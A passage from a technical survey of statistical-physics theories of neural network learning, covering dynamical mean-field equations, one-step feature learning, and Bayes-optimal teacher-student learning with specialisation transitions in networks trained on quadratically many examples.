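with the integral running from 0 to t. Here ξₘ is the contribution of the random initial weights, rₙ is the current error on example n, and gₙ is the gradient signal that returns to the unit. K is the two-time kernel of the layer below. A similar equation describes the gradient signals. A solver guesses the kernels, simulates many units, calculates new kernels from their responses, and repeats until nothing changes.

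Lauditi and colleagues used this method to predict the final test loss of networks with one hidden layer of about 1,000 units, both fully connected and convolutional, on CIFAR-10. The predicted curves closely matched those of the trained networks, and the convolutional network did better with large training sets. But the amount of computation grows as the cube of the number of examples times the cube of the number of time steps.

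After long training with weight decay, the initial weights no longer influence the final prediction, which can be computed by ridge regression with the network's final tangent kernel. This does not hold without weight decay. In a network with 5,000 hidden units trained on 300 images, the final kernel did not reproduce the final predictions because the initial weights still affected them.

Even with weight decay, the end point of training can depend on the run. For a single example with label 1 and one hidden ReLU layer, the end-point equations give an output of 1 − δ/γ if δ is below γ and zero otherwise. They determine the average squared response of the hidden units but not the full distribution of responses. A linear network that started from non-Gaussian weights still had non-Gaussian responses at the end of training.

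The best time to stop training may also come long before the end. Convolutional networks trained on 100 images had their lowest test loss partway through training at every value of γ, and stronger feature learning made them overfit sooner. The full dynamical theory can predict the error of a network stopped at this minimum, which a theory of the final state cannot, but it has to follow the whole training run.

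### Compute and scaling laws

Theories of training in time can also address how error falls with compute when width and training time are the best for each compute budget. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) solves this problem for random features, extending the power laws of fixed kernels. The model reproduces the scaling of linearised networks, but ordinary networks of several widths, trained for 64 passes through the data, had substantially different exponents. Their kernels changed throughout training, which suggests that predicting these exponents requires a theory of how the kernels evolve.

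### One large gradient step

The first step of gradient descent is simple enough to analyze with random-matrix theory. In the usual setup, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian and the target is a function of one projection, z = w*·x. A single gradient step on one batch of examples updates the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer. Ridge regression then fits the output weights on P fresh examples.

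Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, prove a formula for the resulting test error when P, N, N0 and the learning rate all grow in proportion. With a large enough first batch, the step changes the weights of unit i to approximately

wᵢ + uᵢw*,

where uᵢ is proportional to the learning rate and to the unit's initial output weight. The unit then receives wᵢ·x + uᵢz. Averaged over the random part, its response is a nonlinear function of z, which the output weights can use to fit the target. If the learning rate grows only as √N0, uᵢ shrinks to zero and the frozen-layer theory still applies.

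The initial output weights therefore affect what the network can learn. For an odd activation, if these weights all have the same magnitude, every unit provides the same function of z up to sign. With several magnitudes, the units provide several functions that the regression can combine.

Physicists had already used the replica method to derive the error formula for a simplified version of this network. Dandi and colleagues prove that the simplification is valid if the first batch is larger than N0^(1+ε) for some positive ε. With a batch proportional to N0, the random part of the weights becomes uneven across directions, and the simplified model no longer describes it correctly. The target must also have a linear component, because otherwise u is zero and the first step does not find w*.

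For deep linear networks, *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* gives the kernel of every layer after one step under mean-field scaling. With K the input kernel and η the learning rate, layer ℓ has the kernel

K + (η²d/P²) Kyyᵀ K, with d = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6.

The factor d is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth, so deeper layers change much more at the same learning rate. Ridge regression with this kernel multiplies the original ridge prediction by a number of at least 1. This restores some of the signal that the ridge penalty shrank, but it also amplifies noise. Without a ridge penalty, the prediction does not change.

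In this model, the step can never beat ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty if the inputs vary equally in all directions, as many theories of feature learning assume. It can help if the inputs have extra variance along a direction that matters for the target. For P/N0 = 0.2 and 11 times the normal variance along that direction, the theory guarantees an advantage when the squared alignment between the direction and the target is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance.

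### What infinitely wide networks can learn

An infinitely wide network that learns features might in principle have abilities that no finite network shares. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that this is not so for a broad class of tasks. The inputs are lists of N0 binary values, the depth is fixed, and the activation is bounded, smooth enough and not a polynomial. For each target, they define the reduced entropy

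s = −(1/N) log(probability that a random network has an error below ε),

in the limit of large N. It measures, per unit, how unlikely a random network is to compute the target.

The theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent, up to polynomial factors:

- an infinitely wide network can learn the target from a number of examples polynomial in N0;
- a network of polynomial width can learn it from polynomially many examples;
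- some network of polynomial width can compute it accurately;
- its reduced entropy is polynomial in N0.

Vaintrob and Hänni turn an infinite network into a finite one by selecting a polynomial number of its units. They keep each selected unit's behaviour along the few directions that the data have changed and replace the rest with fresh random weights. The finite network matches the original to a chosen accuracy on every input. In the other direction, they copy each unit of a small network many times with a little noise. Only a limited number of different units need copying, so a wide random network has a large enough probability of resembling the result.

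Fixed kernels fail this test because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, which small networks can compute. A parity is whether the number of ones in a chosen part of the input is odd or even. The theorem therefore separates mean-field learning from kernel regression, but it doesn't give the learning curve of either. The polynomials can have high degree, especially in deep networks, and the constants are not practical. The result also applies only to networks drawn from the Gibbs distribution, and a training algorithm may not find such a network in a reasonable time.

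## Networks with as many examples as parameters

A network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units has 11,325 weights. The proportional limit provides only a few hundred examples, too few to determine those weights. Cui and colleagues found that, for a random target, the best student then does no better than tuned ridge regression. If the number of examples P instead grows in proportion to N0², and the width N in proportion to N0, the data can determine the teacher's weights, and the student can also learn the nonlinear part of the target.

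Barbier and colleagues calculated the lowest possible test error in this limit for a student matched to its teacher in architecture, weight distribution and noise level. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the weights have variance 1, and α₂ = P/N0² is the quadratic load. The lowest possible test error is the same whether the student is given the output weights or has to learn them, because there are only N of them.

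### The target as a sum of polynomials

Apart from a constant, any activation function is a sum of Hermite polynomials:

σ(h) = μ₁h + (μ₂/2)(h² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(h³ − 3h) + …

The target therefore splits into parts that are uncorrelated over Gaussian inputs: a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The part of degree k has variance μₖ²/k! if the output weights have mean zero. The table gives each part's share of the total variance and, for 150 inputs, the number of coefficients that describe it.

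| Part | Coefficients | Share, ReLU | Share, tanh(2h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 150 | 73% | 84% |
| Quadratic | about 11,000 | 23% | 0% |
| Cubic and higher | over 500,000 | 3% | 16% |

With N0² = 22,500 examples, the student can learn the linear part almost perfectly and much of the quadratic part, though it cannot learn the higher parts one coefficient at a time. But the coefficients of all the parts come from the same 11,250 hidden weights, so a student whose units align with the teacher's learns every part at once. Physicists found this alignment, called specialisation, in committee machines in the 1990s.

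### Quadratic units

Hidden units that square their input show how much a student can learn without specialising. The output depends on the hidden weights only through the N0 × N0 matrix

S = (1/√(N·N0)) Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ,

and each label is a noisy weighted sum of the entries of S. If all output weights are equal, a rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves S unchanged. The rotated weights are just as probable under a Gaussian prior, so no amount of data can identify the individual units. Binary weights are different, because a rotation usually makes them non-binary. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, predict that networks with binary weights can specialise even with quadratic units.

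*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) studies the Gaussian case. The problem reduces to denoising, which means recovering S from a single noisy copy Y = √x S + Z. Here Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with variance 1/N0 per entry, and x is a signal-to-noise ratio that grows with the amount of data.

Random-matrix theory gives the eigenvalues of S, but its eigenvectors can point in any direction. Summing over the possible matrices therefore requires an average over all rotations O,

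average of exp[(θN0/2) Tr(O S Oᵀ Y)],

with θ a number that depends on x. This is the HCIZ integral, named after Harish-Chandra, Itzykson and Zuber. Its limit for large matrices is usually intractable, but denoising with Gaussian noise is one of the few exceptions. The fraction of S that remains unknown is then

m(x) = (1/x)[1 − (4π²/3) ∫ ρ(y)³ dy],

where ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of Y. If N is much larger than N0, the entries of S are almost independent and m(x) = 1/(1 + x), which is the error of shrinking each entry separately. In a narrower network the eigenvalues of S have a distinctive distribution, and using it reduces the error a little.

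### Combining replicas with the matrix integral

For a general activation function, S does not contain everything the student can learn. The calculation starts by giving n students and the teacher the same new input.

1. Assume that their outputs are jointly Gaussian. The average over inputs then requires only the covariance of two networks' outputs. This is Σₖ (μₖ²/k!)Rₖ, where Rₖ is 1/N times the sum, over all pairs of units i and j, of vᵢvⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ′/N0)ᵏ. The weights w belong to one network and w′ to the other.
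2. Reduce this infinite list of order parameters. Units that do not match have an overlap of about 1/√N0. There are N² such pairs, so together they contribute at most about N/N0^(k/2) to Rₖ. This vanishes for k of 3 or more but not for k = 2. What remains is the quadratic overlap R₂ and the overlap Q(v) between matching units with output weight v. (R₁ takes its maximum value, since the student learns the linear part perfectly.)
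3. Count the weight settings that share these values. R₂ involves products of four weights, which defeats the usual method. Barbier and colleagues therefore integrate over the matrices S instead. They replace the true distribution of S at given Q with a simpler one, in which S comes from Gaussian weights and an exponential factor couples the replicas. The strength of the coupling, τ, makes the average overlap between two replicas' matrices correct.
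4. Assume replica symmetry and let n go to zero. The sum over matrices turns into the denoising problem for quadratic units, and the HCIZ integral gives its value.

Step 3 lets the method handle binary weights, even though the HCIZ integral requires matrices without preferred directions. An easier approximation treats the entries of S as independent. For ReLU units, this approximation predicted that specialisation would start at too large a training set, and it matched the measured overlaps much less well than the full method did.

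Barbier and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption in ReLU networks with 300 inputs, 150 hidden units and 270,000 training examples. The teacher's output and the part of the student's output uncorrelated with it both matched the predicted Gaussian distributions. In a joint test of the two networks' outputs, the result differed from the prediction by 1.5 per cent on average.

### The equations for one hidden layer

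Let g(q) be the sum of μₖ²qᵏ/k! over all k from 3 upwards, so that g(1) is the variance of the cubic and higher parts. Let M be the fraction of the quadratic part that the student has not learned, and let D be the excess test error plus the label noise Δ. For Gaussian hidden weights the equations are

- M = m(τ + α₂μ₂²/D);
- Q(v) = s/(1 + s), with s = [P/(N·N0)] v²g′(Q(v))/D + a correction from the matrix S;
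- D = Δ + ½μ₂²M + g(1) − E v²g(Q(v)).

E is an average over the output weights, and τ solves m(τ) = 1 − E v²Q(v)². The correction vanishes for activations with μ₂ = 0, such as tanh. If there are several solutions, the one with the largest average log Z gives the optimal error.

Everything the student has not yet learned counts as noise in D. Once some units align, D falls and others can align more easily.

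### The universal phase

Since g starts with a cubic term, g′(0) is zero and Q = 0 always solves the equations. At small loads it is also the best solution, and the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the target without aligning any of its units with the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error is the same for Gaussian and binary hidden weights.

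For N much larger than N0, the equations reduce to ridge regression on the quadratic terms. In terms of the function h from linear regression, the excess error is

½μ₂² h((Δ + g(1))/(½μ₂²), 2α₂) + g(1).

Kernel regression with the best penalty has the same error. With ReLU units and Δ = 0.1, the error falls from 0.091 when P is far below N0² to 0.050 at P = N0² and 0.028 at P = 3N0². A narrower network can do slightly better by using the eigenvalues of S. For N = N0/2, P = 5N0² and Δ = 0.0001, Barbier and colleagues predict an error of 0.0122 in the universal phase, compared with 0.0125 from the formula. The specialised solution has an error of about 0.00001.

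For tanh units there is no quadratic part to learn, so the error stays at g(1) until the student specialises.

### The jump

If μ₂ = 0 and all output weights are equal, the equations have a single unknown Q, and the best solution maximises

½ ln(1 − Q) + Q/2 − [P/(2N·N0)] ln(Δ + g(1) − g(Q)).

The first two terms are the entropy, as for the spherical perceptron. The table gives the solution for tanh(2h) units and Δ = 0.1.

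| Examples per weight | Overlap Q | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0 | 0.103 |
| 3.5, after the jump | 0.83 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.012 |

Kernel regression would stay at 0.103 in every row. For larger training sets, the network's error approaches Δ × (number of weights)/P, the classical law for when the data determine a model's parameters.

If the output weights differ, units with large output weights specialise first, because each unit's signal is proportional to v². Barbier and colleagues tried output weights of ±0.45 and ±1.34, which give the stronger units nine times the signal of the weaker ones. The stronger units specialised first and accounted for most of the improvement. With tanh units, the weaker ones followed at a quadratic load of about 5. If the output weights follow a Gaussian distribution, these transitions form a continuous series, and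 the weakest units stay unaligned even at large loads.

Unequal output weights also make specialisation start earlier. In ReLU networks with N = N0/2 and Δ = 0.0001, it starts at a quadratic load of 0.22 when all output weights are 1, but at 0.02 when they are Gaussian.

### Simulations near the teacher

The main test used networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, with ReLU or tanh(2h) activations. Barbier and colleagues started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo close to the teacher's weights, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves. They also trained random-features models with 33,750 frozen units, about three times the number of weights in the network, and chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation. These models had a higher error than the networks.

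The sampler's error was measured on single networks. Since the teacher is statistically like any other sampled network, a sampled student has exactly twice the error of the average prediction, so halving the student's error gives the optimal error.

The measured overlaps also agreed with the theory for both the four-valued and the Gaussian output weights. The theory was again accurate in a separate test with 150 inputs, binary hidden weights and activations made of quadratic and cubic Hermite polynomials, even though binary weights have preferred directions.

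### Correlated inputs and MNIST images

Correlated Gaussian inputs with covariance C are equivalent to independent inputs with correlated weights. If the activation has no quadratic part (μ₂ = 0), only the entropy in the theory changes, and it then depends on the eigenvalues of C. Stronger correlations reduced the optimal error for tanh networks. For activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU, the corresponding matrix integral has no known solution.

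Barbier and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels to keep sampling feasible. All 60,000 training images give a quadratic load of only 2.9. The theory used only the images' covariance and matched the measured error except at small loads. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to a few very large eigenvalues, which the theory leaves out. The theory also worked when the inputs were the outputs of a random nonlinear layer. In both cases a random teacher network supplied the labels, so the results show that the theory works with realistic inputs but not that it predicts errors on digit recognition.

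### Two hidden layers

For networks with two hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues require μ₂ = 0. The student can learn the first layer's weights, the second layer's weights, and the product of the two weight matrices to different degrees. It can partly learn the product without learning either matrix, much as it can learn S without learning the individual units.

Specialisation starts in the first layer. In the equations, the second layer's overlap is always multiplied by a function of the first layer's overlap, so the second layer cannot align until the first has. The first-layer units have unequal strengths even if the final output weights are all equal, because each unit influences the output through the whole second layer. Its effective output weight is a sum of many random terms, which is close to Gaussian. The units with the largest sums align first.

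For tanh units, N = N0/2 and Gaussian output weights, the second layer begins to specialise near a quadratic load of 2.8, which is 3.7 examples per weight. The weights between strong first-layer units and strong second-layer units align first, and the others follow as the training set grows. Sampled networks with 200 inputs showed the same pattern. With equal output weights, the second layer and the product specialise together in a sharp jump.

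### Why deeper targets need more data

For three or more hidden layers, the number of partial products grows quickly. Barbier and colleagues avoid them by also requiring μ₁ = 0, for example by subtracting the linear part from tanh. All layers must then specialise together. With equal output weights and σ scaled to unit variance, the covariance of the student's and teacher's outputs is

g(Q(L) g(Q(L−1) ⋯ g(Q(1)) ⋯ )),

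where Q(ℓ) is the overlap in layer ℓ.

Purely cubic units, with g(q) = q³, show the effect of depth. If every layer has an overlap of 0.9 with the teacher, the covariance is 0.9³ = 0.73 for one hidden layer but only 0.9¹² = 0.28 for two. Each later layer magnifies mistakes in the earlier ones, so the weights must be more accurate before the error starts to fall. For N = N0, Gaussian weights and Δ = 0.2, the theory predicts that specialisation starts at about 1.5N0² examples for one hidden layer and 5.2N0² for two. The two-layer target needs more than three times as much data, although it has only twice as many hidden weights.

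After the jump in the two-layer example, the overlap is 0.99 in the first layer and 0.98 in the second. Barbier and colleagues' calculations for up to five layers also show the overlap decreasing from the first hidden layer to the last. Simulations of up to three layers agreed with the predicted errors, but the networks had only 50 inputs, and sometimes 30, because the sampler did not move away from its starting point in larger three-layer networks.

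These results hold for targets that are deep random networks, so they do not show that a deeper student needs more data to learn a given task.

### Yoshino's theory of deep perceptron networks

An earlier replica theory predicted a different order. Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, studies networks of L layers with N perceptrons each. Each perceptron receives c inputs, where c is large but much smaller than N, and each example specifies N outputs instead of one. The student networks exactly reproduce the teacher's outputs on all P examples. These examples supply N·P output values for N·c·L weights, so at a fixed load (P/c), deeper networks have more weights per output value.

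In this theory the student matches the teacher well near the input and near the output, but much less in the middle. *From complex to simple* (2019), the first version of the theory, calls this profile "crystal-liquid-crystal". The theory's phase transitions apply to infinitely wide networks and become gradual changes at finite width. The 2019 paper left simulations of the teacher-student case for later, and in Yoshino's 2023 simulations the profile agreed qualitatively with the theory.

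The output side probably learns early here because every example constrains all N units of the last layer, whereas in the networks of Barbier and colleagues each example supplies a single number. Yoshino also found that students can still generalise when L is very large, even though their middle layers barely resemble the teacher's.

### The time needed to specialise

The formula for tanh units suggests that the teacher's weights are hard to find from a random start. Near Q = 0, alignment reduces entropy in proportion to Q², while the gain from a better fit grows only as Q³. A slightly aligned student is therefore less probable than an unaligned one, however large the training set, and a random walk has to cross this barrier. One unit can align by itself, and its barrier is proportional to N0, so the waiting time would be exponential in N0.

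Barbier and colleagues observed such waiting times. From a random start, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the universal error and stayed there longer as N0 grew. Adam behaved similarly at a quadratic load of 5, more than 20 times the load at which specialisation becomes optimal for the ReLU network with equal output weights. For that network, an exponential in N0 fitted Adam's waiting times much better than a power law. Output weights of random sign gave the same result, though less clearly. With Gaussian output weights, the two fits were about equally good, so the evidence is inconclusive. Networks with binary hidden weights and discrete output weights specialised only if the sampler started near the teacher.

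These fits cover a limited range of sizes and do not prove hardness. One fast algorithm reliably reaches the universal error. It estimates the linear part, subtracts it from the labels, and denoises S's eigenvalues. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N0 can do better on the hard targets. If so, the achievable learning curve for tanh units with equal output weights is flat throughout this range of P, even though the optimal curve drops at 3.5 examples per weight.

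The error at which Adam plateaus also fits the theory. The average of s sampled networks should have (s + 1)/s times the universal error. For ReLU units, Adam's plateau error was twice the universal error, the same as for a single sampled network. A student with 500 hidden units, five times as many as its teacher, reached the error predicted for s = 5. Extra width can therefore replace averaging over several networks, but it did not bring the student any closer to specialising. For tanh units, Adam came close to the universal error even when the student was the same size as the teacher, probably because only a linear function is learnable in that case.

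With two hidden layers of tanh units and equal output weights, the sampler reached a better plateau, where only the first layer had specialised. The theory predicts the error on this plateau. In the same setting, Adam stayed at the universal error, for unknown reasons. Only small networks, with 50 inputs, specialised fully from a random start.

### How secure the theory is

Mathematicians have proved replica symmetry for a broad class of matched problems, so assuming it is safer here than in most replica calculations. The Gaussian assumption and the simplified distribution of S remain unproved. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the one-layer theory is exact for μ₂ = 0, where S drops out, and they give a partial proof. They are also confident about the restricted activations used for three or more layers.

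The evidence is weaker where the calculation involves matrix integrals. For quadratic units with Gaussian weights, a rigorous result by other authors rules out specialisation at any load, but solving the general equations numerically predicts some specialisation if N is below about N0. The two values of log Z differ by at most about 1 per cent, so numerical error may explain the discrepancy. In one set of simulations with both quadratic and cubic terms, the final quadratic overlap also differed from the prediction by about 1 per cent, which could be a finite-size effect or a flaw in the approximation.

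All the predicted curves also assume a student matched to its teacher. Barbier and colleagues expect the method to extend to a teacher with a different architecture and to training by minimising the loss, but replica symmetry could fail in those cases.
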